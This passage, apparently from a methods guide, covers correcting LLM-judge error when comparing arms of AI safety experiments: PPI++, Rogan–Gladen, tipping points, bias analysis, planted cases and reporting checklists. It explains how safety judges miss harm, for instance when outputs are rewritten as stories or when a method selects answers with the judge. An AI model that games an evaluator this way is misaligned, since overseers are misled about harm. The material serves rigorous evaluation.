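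The differences in interval width grow as the judge gets worse. Chen and colleagues simulated 2,000 outputs scored by judges whose sensitivity and specificity were between 60% and 80%. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary subtraction. With the worst judge, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ ones.

Lee et al. and Chen et al. recommend different methods mainly because they assume different kinds of audit. When the labels come from outside the arm under study, only the Rogan–Gladen formula allows the harm rate in the labelled data to differ from the rate in that arm. When people have labelled a random sample of each arm, both the formula and PPI++ are valid in large samples, and PPI++ is the better choice.

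### When should researchers drop the judge?

An audit's human labels can estimate the effect without the judge. In the example, 200 labels per arm give an interval from −19.3 to −0.7. Adding the judge's labels and subtracting their estimated error gives the precision of about 340 human labels per arm, and PPI++ raises this to about 430. That saving is worthwhile, but it comes from an example in which the judge is fairly accurate and harm is common.

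When harm is rare, ordinary subtraction can give a noisier estimate than the human labels alone. In the example treatment arm, where 2% of outputs are harmful, the judge's false alarms outnumber the harmful outputs by more than two to one. Even with unlimited judged outputs, the subtraction estimate for that arm has about 2.5 times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone. PPI++ avoids this by lowering the weight on the judge's scores to about 0.27, but it then reduces the variance by at most 23% compared with using only the human labels.

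A more accurate judge would help, though there is a limit. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a theoretical result that debiasing can at best halve the number of human labels needed when a judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates. A judge that is right 98% of the time meets this condition if 98% of an arm's outputs are harmless.

Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which a judge corrected with the Rogan–Gladen formula beats human labels alone, assuming equal sensitivity and specificity and unlimited judged outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the judge helps only when between 17% and 83% of outputs are harmful. At 95%, the range is 6% to 94%. Below about 85%, the judge never helps. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, Lee and colleagues found that no judge they evaluated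 had yet met these conditions, although stronger judges came closer.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with more recent models in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. Eight models answered exam questions and graded one another, giving 56 judge-model pairs. With a Rogan–Gladen correction, using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 pairs on a text exam and in none on an exam with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when it graded GPT-5.5, but using it would have required about four times as many human labels as having people grade a random sample. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been about 81% accurate.

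These results somewhat understate the value of judges, because the Rogan–Gladen formula is the least precise of the corrections. But PPI++ can't improve precision much when the judge's labels carry little information. Chen and colleagues tried it on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with 41 to 49 human labels per pair. Its 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average. By the usual formula, the human labels alone would give a width of about 0.23 to 0.26, so the judges seem to have added no precision. Egami and colleagues found something similar for a model that detected toxic text with 57% accuracy. The correction removed a bias of 35 points, but its typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 from the human labels alone.

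*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb: a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and the human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if the squared correlation is below 0.2. In the running example, the squared correlation is 0.73 in the baseline arm and 0.53 in the treatment arm. In the arm with 2% harm it is only 0.23, even though the judge has the same error rates there as in the baseline arm.

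Arawjo's software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. With so few labels, the PPI++ weight is a noisy estimate, so Arawjo adds a method to stabilise it. When harm is rare, even 15 labels are far too few. If 2% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 15 will contain no harmful output about three quarters of the time.

If researchers drop the judge, their main result should be the difference between the two arms' human-labelled harmful rates, weighted by the audit probabilities. The judge can still help them choose which outputs to label. They should use a pilot audit to decide whether to drop the judge, before they have seen the effect under either method, so that they can't pick the estimate they prefer.

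## What can be said with few or no human labels?

Without human labels from the treatment arm, researchers can't estimate how much worse the judge is there, but they can calculate how much worse it would have to be for a useless method to produce the observed effect. If that gap is implausibly large, the method probably had some effect. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, which checks how far a conclusion depends on an assumption and is unrelated to a judge's sensitivity. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025) calls this version a tipping-point analysis because it finds the error rates that would overturn the conclusion.

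### Finding the tipping point

Suppose that in the running example, where the observed effect is −13 points, the researchers audited only the baseline arm. They know the baseline's true harm rate (40%) and the judge's sensitivity (90%) and specificity (95%) on baseline outputs. For the treatment arm, they know only that the judge flags 26% of outputs.

If the method did nothing, 40% of treatment outputs are harmful too, and the judge's error rates under treatment must satisfy

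0.40 × Se₁ + 0.60 × (1 − Sp₁) = 0.26

If specificity stays at 95%, false alarms account for 3 of the 26 points, and the other 23 must come from harmful outputs. Sensitivity would therefore have to fall by 32.5 points, to 0.23 / 0.40 = 57.5%, to explain the whole result.

A change in specificity alone could not explain the effect of −13 points, because a judge with 90% sensitivity and no false alarms would still flag 36% of the outputs. But sensitivity and specificity can change together, and each row below shows a combination that would make a useless method appear to have this effect.

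| Specificity under treatment | Sensitivity under treatment | Fall in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 25 points |
| 97% | 60.5% | 29.5 points |
| 95% (no change) | 57.5% | 32.5 points |
| 90% | 50% | 40 points |

To draw the boundary, put the change in specificity on the horizontal axis and the change in sensitivity on the vertical axis. The combinations lie on a straight line:

ΔSe = −32.5 points + 1.5 × ΔSp

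The method reduced harm at points above the line and increased harm at points below it. The line stops at ΔSp = +5, where specificity reaches 100%. The real judge in this example, whose sensitivity fell by 15 points, is well above the line.

Allowing for sampling error brings the tipping point closer. With 1,000 outputs per arm, the 95% interval for the observed effect runs from −17.1 to −8.9 points. Repeating the calculation with −8.9 puts the tipping point at a sensitivity of about 68%, so a fall of 22 points would be enough to make the data compatible with no effect. A stronger claim also has a closer tipping point. A claim that the method cut harm by at least 5 points fails once sensitivity drops below 65%, even before allowing for sampling error.

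The result is much more fragile when harm is rare. Suppose the same judge flags 8.4% of baseline outputs and 6.7% of treatment outputs, and 4% of baseline outputs are harmful. A rise in specificity from 95% on baseline outputs to 96.8% on treatment outputs would explain the whole effect, and few people could rule that out without labels.

Researchers with no labels from either arm can conclude less. If a method has no real effect, the observed drop is a weighted average of the fall in the judge's sensitivity and the rise in its specificity, so a drop of 13 points requires at least one of these changes to be 13 points or more.

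### Is that much error plausible?

A reader can compare the tipping point with how much similar judges have changed in tests. Eiras and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity fell by 24 points when a model rewrote answers as stories. If the judge in our example lost 24 points of sensitivity and also stopped raising false alarms, a useless method would show an effect of −12.6 points, nearly the whole result of −13. That result would therefore be weak evidence for a method that turned every answer into a story, but much better evidence for a method that only added bullet points, since these hardly affected the judges in the same tests.

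If the treatment method used the judge to choose its answers, the judge's sensitivity in the treatment arm could be close to zero, and the tipping point would not be reassuring, whatever its value.

A few human labels can help a lot if they come from treatment outputs that the judge passed. Suppose each arm has 1,000 outputs, and 400 treatment outputs would be harmful if the method did nothing. The judge flagged only 260 treatment outputs. If the method did nothing, at least 140 of the 740 passed outputs, or 19%, must be harmful, whatever the judge's specificity. If annotators read 20 of the passed outputs at random and found no harm, it would be hard to believe that the method did nothing, since the chance of that result would then be under 2%.

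In the running example, though, about 10% of the passed outputs are harmful, and it would take around 100 labels to tell 10% from 19% with similar confidence. That is still far fewer labels than a full audit needs, but it tests only whether the method had an effect, without estimating the effect's size.

### Bounds on the true effect

Researchers can also start from the largest difference in error rates that they consider credible. Schultzberg shows that if neither error rate differs between the arms by more than some limit, the true effect lies between

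(observed effect − limit) / J₀ and (observed effect + limit) / J₀

In the running example, a limit of 5 points gives a range from −21.2 to −9.4, and a limit of 10 points gives −27.1 to −3.5. For small effects, the range soon becomes too wide to be useful. Schultzberg gives the example of a product change with a true gain of 2.0 points and an observed effect of −0.25. In that case, a limit of 3 points gives a range from −3.8 to +3.2.

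The formula can give too wide a range when a judge's error rates are already near 0% or 100%. With a limit of 15 points, the upper end in the running example is +2.4, but only because the formula lets specificity rise from 95% to 110%. Capping specificity at 100% moves the upper end to −5.3.

VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, give a bound for ratios. If the method did not increase harm, then

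true ratio ≤ observed ratio / m

Here each ratio is the treatment's harmful rate divided by the baseline's. The factor m is the smaller of two numbers, the treatment sensitivity divided by the baseline sensitivity and the treatment false positive rate divided by the baseline false positive rate. The bound holds because the judge flags at least m times as many treatment outputs as it would with its baseline error rates, and error rates that are equal in both arms can only bring a ratio closer to 1.

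The observed ratio in the running example is 26/39, or 0.67. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 75% and specificity stayed the same, m is 0.83 and the true ratio is at most 0.80. The method therefore cut harm by at least 20%, and the true cut was 25%.

For judge error to explain the whole effect, m must be 0.67 or less. Sensitivity would have to fall to 60%, or the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 3.3%. The second change is small, but as we have already seen, specificity alone can't explain this result. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it can rule out judge error as the full explanation but can't establish it. It is most useful when researchers know too little about the baseline to draw the exact boundary.

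VanderWeele and Li also compare differential error with confounding, in which another factor affects both the treatment and the outcome. To explain away a risk ratio of 1.1, an unmeasured confounder would need a risk ratio of 1.43 with both the treatment and the outcome, while differential error would need a ratio of only 1.1. Sending the same prompts to both arms removes most concern about confounding but doesn't address differential judge error.

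### Drawing error rates from a distribution

A tipping point doesn't show how likely the error rates on either side of it are. Probabilistic bias analysis tries to include that information. Lash, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis*, describe the usual procedure, which for a judge would go as follows:

1. State a probability distribution for the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each arm.
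2. Draw one value of each at random.
3. Use them to correct the effect, for example with the Rogan–Gladen formula.
4. Add random variation to represent sampling error.
5. Repeat thousands of times, and report the median and the middle 95% of the corrected effects.

Fox, Maclehose and Lash, in *SAS and R code for probabilistic quantitative bias analysis*, supply code that researchers can adapt to their own data.

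Probabilistic bias analysis can sharply reduce confidence in a result. Lash and colleagues cite more than a dozen studies that linked electromagnetic fields in the home to childhood leukaemia. Conventional pooling gave a relative risk between 1.3 and 2.3, and some groups called for moving power lines. After the bias analysis, the credible range easily included no effect, as well as effects too large to be consistent with national health data.

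However, the output depends heavily on the distributions. In the next table, three researchers analyse the same verdicts from the running example. They agree on every error rate except sensitivity under treatment, for which each researcher uses a different range and treats all values in it as equally likely. The figures leave out sampling error.

| Assumed sensitivity under treatment | Median effect | Middle 95% of effects |
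|---|---|---|
| 85% to 95% | −15.3 | −16.6 to −13.8 |
| 60% to 90% | −10.0 | −15.1 to −2.3 |
| 50% to 90% | −7.7 | −15.0 to +5.7 |

The first researcher gets the narrowest range, and it excludes the true effect of −10. The third can't rule out that the method increased harm. The data don't favour any of the guesses over the others, and the ranges differ only because the guesses do. As Gerlach-Wood and colleagues explain, an interval from this kind of simulation can't necessarily be read directly as a probability about the true effect. Presenting the first range as a 95% confidence interval would be a mistake.

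The distributions for the two arms should also be correlated, because one judge scores both, and if its sensitivity is high in one arm it is probably high in the other. Lash and colleagues warn that ignoring the correlation can make the results more misleading than the original interval. Suppose a researcher gives sensitivity a mean of 85% and a standard deviation of 5 points in each arm. The gap between the arms is usually within 14 points if the draws are independent, but within 4.4 points if their correlation is 0.9.

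A researcher who gives both distributions the same mean and a nearly perfect correlation has more or less assumed non-differential error, and can miss a real difference in judge error between the arms. If there is a specific reason to expect lower sensitivity under treatment, the treatment distribution needs a lower mean.

Some guesses about a judge's error rates conflict with the data. If a judge that beats chance flags 6.7% of an arm's outputs, its specificity there must be at least 93.3%, because with a lower specificity it would flag more than 6.7% even if no outputs were harmful. If a researcher drew specificity values uniformly from 90% to 98%, 41% of the draws would give a negative harm rate. Software such as the R package episensr discards these impossible draws. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that reads head scans, reports the proportion of its 50,000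 draws that it kept, as a check on its assumptions. Safety researchers should do the same, because a high discard rate means that the remaining draws no longer follow the stated distribution.

Reporting results under several sets of assumptions is safer than choosing one. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* includes one scenario with equal error and two with differential error. A safety paper could report results under both an optimistic and a pessimistic guess about the judge's sensitivity in the treatment arm.

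### When the judge's label defines the treatment

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, gives a worked example of tipping points for a language-model judge. To test whether people stop using a chatbot after it refuses a request, Kireyev compares conversations in which a model refused with conversations in which the same model answered a similar prompt. In seven of the 13 comparisons precise enough to use, a refusal significantly reduced the share of users who sent another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points.

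In this study the judge labels the treatment, while the outcome comes from the logs. GPT-5.4-mini classified each first answer as a refusal or not, and WildGuard replaced it when a content filter blocked the request. A classification mistake puts a conversation in the wrong arm. The error is differential if its rate depends on whether the user continued. This can happen even though the judge labels only the first answer, because a partial refusal that offers an alternative may both be hard to classify and affect whether the user writes again.

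VanderWeele and Li discuss a medical case with the same structure. Among 2,279 mothers in Peru, those who reported low social support during pregnancy had 1.51 times the odds of depression (95% interval 1.03 to 2.22). The mothers reported their support and their depression at the same time, so depression could have affected their reports of support. Under certain assumptions, depression would have had to change the odds of a given report by a factor of 1.51 to explain the whole association. A factor of 1.03 would have been enough to make the interval include no effect.

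Kireyev follows the approach of Imai and Yamamoto (2010), in *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error*, and asks what share of the labels would have to be wrong. Take GPT-4 Turbo's January 2024 version, for which a refusal cut continuation by 9.8 points. The published figures imply that about 21% of refused users wrote again, and that about 31% would have done so if the model had answered. In the worst case, every answer wrongly labelled a refusal belongs to a user who left. Removing those users raises the continuation rate among the real refusals:

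21.3% / (1 − 0.315) = 31.1%

If 31.5% of the labelled refusals were wrong in this way, refusals had no effect. WildGuard, used as a second judge, disagreed with only 4.5% of them. Across the seven significant results, the error rate at which the effect would disappear was 2.1 to 7.6 times the disagreement rate.

The simple formula was somewhat optimistic because it keeps the estimated 31% fixed, although moving conversations between the arms would change that estimate too. When Kireyev switched the labels and repeated the whole analysis for this model, the effect disappeared at 17.6%, which is still 3.9 times the disagreement rate.

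Errors in the other direction, where a refusal is labelled as answered, are more worrying. For these errors, the tipping points for three of the seven results were only 1.2 to 1.5 times the disagreement rate. WildGuard may also be a poor check on them. In the audit by Chang and colleagues, most of its errors on jailbreak prompts were refusals that it labelled non-refusals. If it does the same here, it will miss some of the refusals that GPT-5.4-mini missed, and the disagreement rate will be too low.

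Kireyev also re-estimated every effect using WildGuard's labels alone. Six of the seven results remained negative and significant, although the confidence intervals did not account for repeat users and were probably too narrow. The seventh, for Vicuna-13b, shrank from −7.1 points to −1.8 and was no longer significant. The two sets of labels were not fully independent, since both used WildGuard's label wherever the content filter had blocked GPT-5.4-mini. The larger effects look fairly secure, but the small ones could depend on the choice of judge.

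### A second judge or a panel

A second judge can score all the outputs in both arms of a safety experiment at little cost. If the two judges' scores give different estimates of the treatment effect, at least one estimate must be off by half the difference or more, though the comparison doesn't show which. In the study of medical chatbots described earlier, the two estimates were 11.6 points apart, so at least one was off by 5.8 points or more.

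Agreement is much harder to interpret, because safety judges often make the same mistakes. Suppose each arm has 1,000 outputs, 400 of them harmful, and the method removes no harm but turns 150 of the harmful outputs into stories. Two judges both miss every story. Each catches 90% of the other harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, and these errors are independent between the judges. The expected results are as follows.

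| | Baseline | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 400 | 400 |
| Outputs each judge flags | 390 | 255 |
| Each judge's sensitivity | 90% | 56% |
| Outputs on which the judges agree | 87% | 90% |

With either judge, the estimated effect of a useless method is −13.5 points. The judges also agree more often in the treatment arm, where they are much less accurate, because they always agree about the stories.

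Comparing the tipping point with the disagreement rate would not expose the error. Of the treatment outputs that the first judge passed, about 23% are harmful, but the second judge flags only 7%. The tipping point would be more than three times the disagreement rate, a margin about as large as some in Kireyev's study, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the effect was real.

A larger panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If their errors were independent, three judges would in principle be enough to estimate an arm's harm rate and each judge's false-positive and false-negative rates without human labels, using the frequencies of the eight possible patterns of verdicts. But harmful stories that every judge misses produce the same pattern as harmless outputs, so the calculation would put the treatment arm's harm rate at around 25% instead of 40%. Adding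 more judges that miss the same stories would not change that.

Lash and colleagues warn that errors are likely to be correlated when two measurements come from the same instrument or data. Judges that share an underlying model, training data or grading prompt are in a similar position. The judges on a panel should therefore differ in all three, and researchers should report the treatment effect separately for each judge, since a majority vote hides their disagreements.

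### Planted cases

Researchers can also test the judge on answers that already have trusted labels. They rewrite each answer in the baseline style and the treatment style, then mix both versions in with the real outputs. If the judge flags 90 of 100 harmful answers in the baseline style but 75 in the treatment style, the treatment style has probably lowered the judge's sensitivity. Harmless answers test specificity in the same way.

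Planting answers with known labels can reveal a fault that every available judge shares, because the labels don't depend on the judges. It also avoids the shortage of harmful outputs in an arm where the method works, since the researchers decide how many to plant. Using the same answers in both styles makes the comparison more precise. People still need to check that the rewriting hasn't changed whether an answer is harmful, as they did for Eiras and colleagues.

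Error rates on the planted cases may differ from those in the experiment. Trusted labels often come from public benchmarks, where harm tends to be obvious, while the harm that remains after a safety method is applied may be subtle. The imitation may also leave out the feature that misleads the judge. And if the method used the judge to filter its answers, the planted answers have not passed through that filter. A large gap on planted cases is therefore good evidence of differential error, but a small gap shows only that the imitated style has little effect on the judge.

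## How should a paper report it?

A paper that compares two arms should report the judge's errors in each arm, in enough detail for a reader to recalculate the effect. Most papers give one agreement figure, such as kappa, for all outputs together, and some give nothing. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) examined 49 studies, of which 13 used no human evaluators to validate the judge. Only 13 of the 49 reported kappa, the most common measure of agreement.

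### What one agreement figure leaves out

*Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) tested defences against web pages written to feed false claims to AI search engines. Its validation is better than most. It used the same judge version, prompt and settings in every condition and reported paired intervals for the effects. Two people labelled 150 answers, and the paper reports their agreement with the judge (kappas of 0.74 and 0.87) and with each other (0.73). But all 150 answers came from the undefended arm, so the validation doesn't measure the judge's errors on defended answers.

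How much differential judge error matters depends on the size of the claimed effect. The judge scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and every disagreement in the audit was by a single step. The best defence cut the average score by 26.5 points. For error alone to produce that cut, the judge would have to score 53% of defended answers one step too low. That is hard to believe, because it disagreed with the two annotators on only 17% and 9% of undefended answers. Error could more plausibly explain Llama Guard 3's small but statistically significant reduction of 3.2 points, which would require one-step errors on only 6.4% of answers.

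*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with research integrity norms, comes closer to what a comparison needs. Three people labelled 1,000 responses, 200 from each of five prompt framings, and the paper reports agreement for each framing. Agreement was lowest for covert prompts, both among the humans and between the humans and the judges. Readers therefore know to be careful with the results for covert prompts, but they can't tell whether the judges overcount or undercount violations there.

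Reporting kappa for each arm doesn't establish whether the judge's error differs between arms, because kappa also depends on how common harm is. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a kappa of 0.85 when 40% of outputs are harmful and 0.61 when 5% are. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which compares situation reports written by aid professionals and by language models, sensibly gives a kappa for each kind of report. One judge's kappa fell from 0.76 on the professional reports to 0.47 on the machine-written ones. The drop could reflect serious differential error, or it could be partly due to a different mix of cases, and the two kappas alone don't show which.

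### What to report

Seven items would let a reader check a comparison:

1. **The judge's exact version, settings and full prompt, and whether any of them differed between the arms.** A summary of the prompt isn't enough. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that four judges reacted about as strongly to cosmetic rewrites of a safety policy as to real changes in its meaning. Providers can also change a model during an experiment, so *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) asks for the model names that came back with the responses as well as the name requested.
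2. **How the researchers drew the audit outputs, and who was blind to what.** Readers need the sampling probabilities to weight the labels. The audit should also test the label behind the headline figure. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) does this because its pipeline combines several judge decisions into each label, and most of those decisions could be right while the combined label is wrong.
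3. **The two-by-two table for each arm.** The counts separate missed harm from false alarms, and anyone who prefers a different correction can apply it.
4. **Sensitivity and specificity in each arm, and the differences between arms, all with intervals.** *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* likewise advises publishing audited error rates for each version of an agent. Without an interval, a reader can't distinguish equal error from a tiny audit.
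5. **The raw and corrected effects side by side.** This shows how far the conclusion depends on the correction, and makes it harder to publish only the more flattering number.
6. **The tipping point.** Readers who distrust the audit can still ask whether the judge could plausibly be that bad.
7. **What the researchers decided in advance to do if the audit failed.** The plan for the situation-report study required agreement of at least 0.7 but didn't name the statistic. All four judges passed on raw agreement, and only one passed on kappa. A usable rule names the statistic, the margin and the consequence, and the paper should give the date when the researchers fixed it.

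If researchers didn't measure something on the list, they should write "unmeasured", as *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* recommends for its own checklist.

### Two published checklists

Two recent lists cover parts of this standard. Fiedler's seven-item checklist, in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, is about estimating accuracy from a judge's verdicts. Bin Safi's minimum list of eight items is about jailbreak success rates.

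| Item | Fiedler | Bin Safi |
|---|---|---|
| Judge version and prompt | No | Yes, with the rubric word for word |
| Audit sampling and blinding | Audit size, and whether the models share one audit | Size, stratification, guidelines and blinding, or a statement that there was no human audit |
| Two-by-two table per arm | No | No, only label counts per judge |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Yes, with intervals | No |
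| Difference between arms | Only in J | No |
| Raw and corrected effects | Must say which one the paper reports | No |
| Tipping point | No | No |
| Plan for a failed audit | "Weaken the claim", but no rule set in advance | No |

The lists have little in common beyond the size of the human-labelled sample and some account of how much the judge's verdicts vary between runs. Fiedler's checklist addresses comparisons, but requires only the difference in J, which can miss a judge that becomes more lenient towards one arm.

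Bin Safi designed the minimum to cost nothing, so a paper can satisfy it without human labels. It requires label counts from every judge but not for every arm. Splitting the counts by arm would also cost nothing, although a "comply" label that disappears under treatment could mean either that the method worked or that the judge no longer detected harm. The minimum also includes a useful item missing from Fiedler's list, the rule for labelling garbled or redirected answers. A paper should print this rule alongside the judge's prompt.

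Crayton's seven-step protocol is closer to the standard above. It requires error counts for each arm, a tolerance fixed in advance and a check of the effect on identical cases. It doesn't require a tipping point, but Crayton calculates a similar figure, the number of reference labels that would have to change to erase an effect. For the weakest of three effects, that number was 7 out of 600.

### A filled-in example

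Suppose each arm of an experiment uses its own random set of 2,000 prompts. Annotators label a simple random sample of 400 outputs from each arm, without knowing which arm an output came from or what verdict the judge gave it. Before the labelling starts, the researchers decide that the corrected effect will be their main result unless the 90% interval for the error in the raw effect lies within 2 points of zero.

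| | Baseline | Treatment | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's harmful rate | 40.0% | 20.0% | −20.0 points (−22.8 to −17.2) |
| Harmful, flagged | 148 | 70 | |
| Harmful, passed | 16 | 26 | |
| Harmless, flagged | 12 | 10 | |
| Harmless, passed | 224 | 294 | |
| Sensitivity | 90% (85% to 94%) | 73% (63% to 81%) | −17 points (−28 to −8) |
| Specificity | 95% (91% to 97%) | 97% (94% to 98%) | +2 points (−2 to +6) |
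| Judge's average error | −1.0 point | −4.0 points | −3.0 points (−6.9 to +0.9) |
| Corrected harmful rate | 41.0% | 24.0% | −17.0 points (−21.5 to −12.5) |

The 90% interval for the error in the effect is −6.3 to +0.3, so the corrected effect becomes the main result. If the method did nothing and specificity stayed the same, sensitivity under treatment would have to be about 41% to produce the raw effect. The results paragraph could read:

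> The judge flagged 40.0% of baseline outputs and 20.0% of treatment outputs, a raw effect of −20.0 points (95% interval −22.8 to −17.2). In a blind audit of 400 random outputs per arm, the judge's sensitivity was 17 points lower under treatment (8 to 28 points lower). Under the rule we set before labelling, this difference makes the corrected effect of −17.0 points (−21.5 to −12.5) our main result. Judge error could explain the whole raw effect only if sensitivity under treatment were about 41%, and we estimate from the audit that it is between 63% and 81%.

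The usual summary of the same audit would be "the judge agreed with human labels on 92% of outputs (κ = 0.81)".

### What each result allows a paper to say

| Audit result | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Similar error | "Differences in judge error between the arms could change the effect by at most 2 points." | "The judge was unbiased." |
| Different error | "The judge was less sensitive to harm under treatment, so the main result is the corrected effect." | "The judge's errors make the raw effect conservative." |
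| Too few labels | "Sensitivity differed by −5 points (95% interval −27 to +17), so the audit cannot show whether the judge erred equally." | "We found no evidence of differential error, so we report the raw effect." |

To report that judge error is similar in both arms, a paper needs an equivalence test, which in this example would take well over 1,000 audited outputs per arm. Even then, equal error still shrinks the raw effect.

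When the judge's error differs between arms, researchers should be careful about claiming which direction the bias runs. In the filled-in example, the audit shows a real drop in sensitivity, but the interval for the error in the effect includes zero, so the paper can't say with confidence that the raw effect exaggerates the benefit.

The interval in the last row comes from an audit in which the judge caught 18 of 20 harmful baseline outputs and 17 of 20 harmful treatment outputs. After an audit like this, a paper can give the raw effect with its tipping point, or a range of possible effects. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) takes the second approach, reporting a set of values when the labelled data don't cover the outputs under study. Crayton would "quarantine" the claim, setting it aside until researchers can resolve it with a better audit.

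### Are audits worth the cost?

For small effects, an audit can require nearly as many labels as an evaluation without the judge. In an example from *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, two agent versions have success rates that differ by 5 percentage points and outcomes that differ on a quarter of 300 tasks. Detecting the difference in success rates takes about 217 labelled pairs without a judge and 202 with a fairly good one. Audits require too much labelling for early experiments, where researchers only want to choose which methods to study further. The paper recommends unaudited judge comparisons for this purpose.

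That argument is much less convincing when a team already pays for human labels. Zheng and colleagues could have drawn 75 of their 150 answers from a defended arm at no extra labelling cost. The estimates of judge error for each arm would have been rough, but the current audit has none for the defended arm.

### Are human labels any truer?

Reference labels are sometimes no more reliable than the judge. In the audit by Zheng and colleagues, the judge agreed with each annotator at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other. A judge can also have a reasonable basis for disagreeing with the reference. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* compared two customer-service agents, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, using a check of the final database as the reference. On retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 9.0 points lower than Claude on the database check but 17.8 points higher when GPT-6 Sol was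 the judge. The judge often penalised Claude for messaging the customer while calling a tool, which the written policy forbids but the database check doesn't cover.

In such a case the two labels measure different things, and the objection is right. The researchers should settle what "harmful" or "successful" means before they call either label an error. Until then, they should report disagreement between the labels separately for each arm.

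When the definition is clear, though, annotators can be useful without being more accurate than the judge, as long as their mistakes are unrelated to the arm. Annotators who are equally noisy in both arms shrink the corrected effect on average, whereas a judge with unequal error can reverse it. Researchers can also check whether errors in the reference labels favor one arm. In the same paper, a separate language model reviewed 175 coding patches that had failed their tests but that most judges had accepted. It disputed the test result for 23% of them, but no more often for stronger agents than for weaker ones (a correlation of −0.003). This is some evidence that label errors don't bias the comparison, although the reviewer could make the same mistakes as the judges.

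### Do large effects need an audit?

A large observed effect isn't necessarily a large true effect. With GPT-6 Sol as the judge, GPT-4o led by 17.8 points (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1), but the database check showed a difference in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Sol judged these tasks poorly, with a J of only 0.11, so even a pooled audit would have revealed a problem. A team that skipped the audit because the effect was large would have had no warning.

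The objection is right when the tipping point is far beyond any error the judge could plausibly make and the safety method didn't use the judge to train the model or choose its answers. The 26.5-point reduction in *Counter-GEO-Bench* is probably such a case. Even there, the argument supports only the claim that the defence works. A paper that says the defence cut attack success by nearly half still needs labels from both arms.
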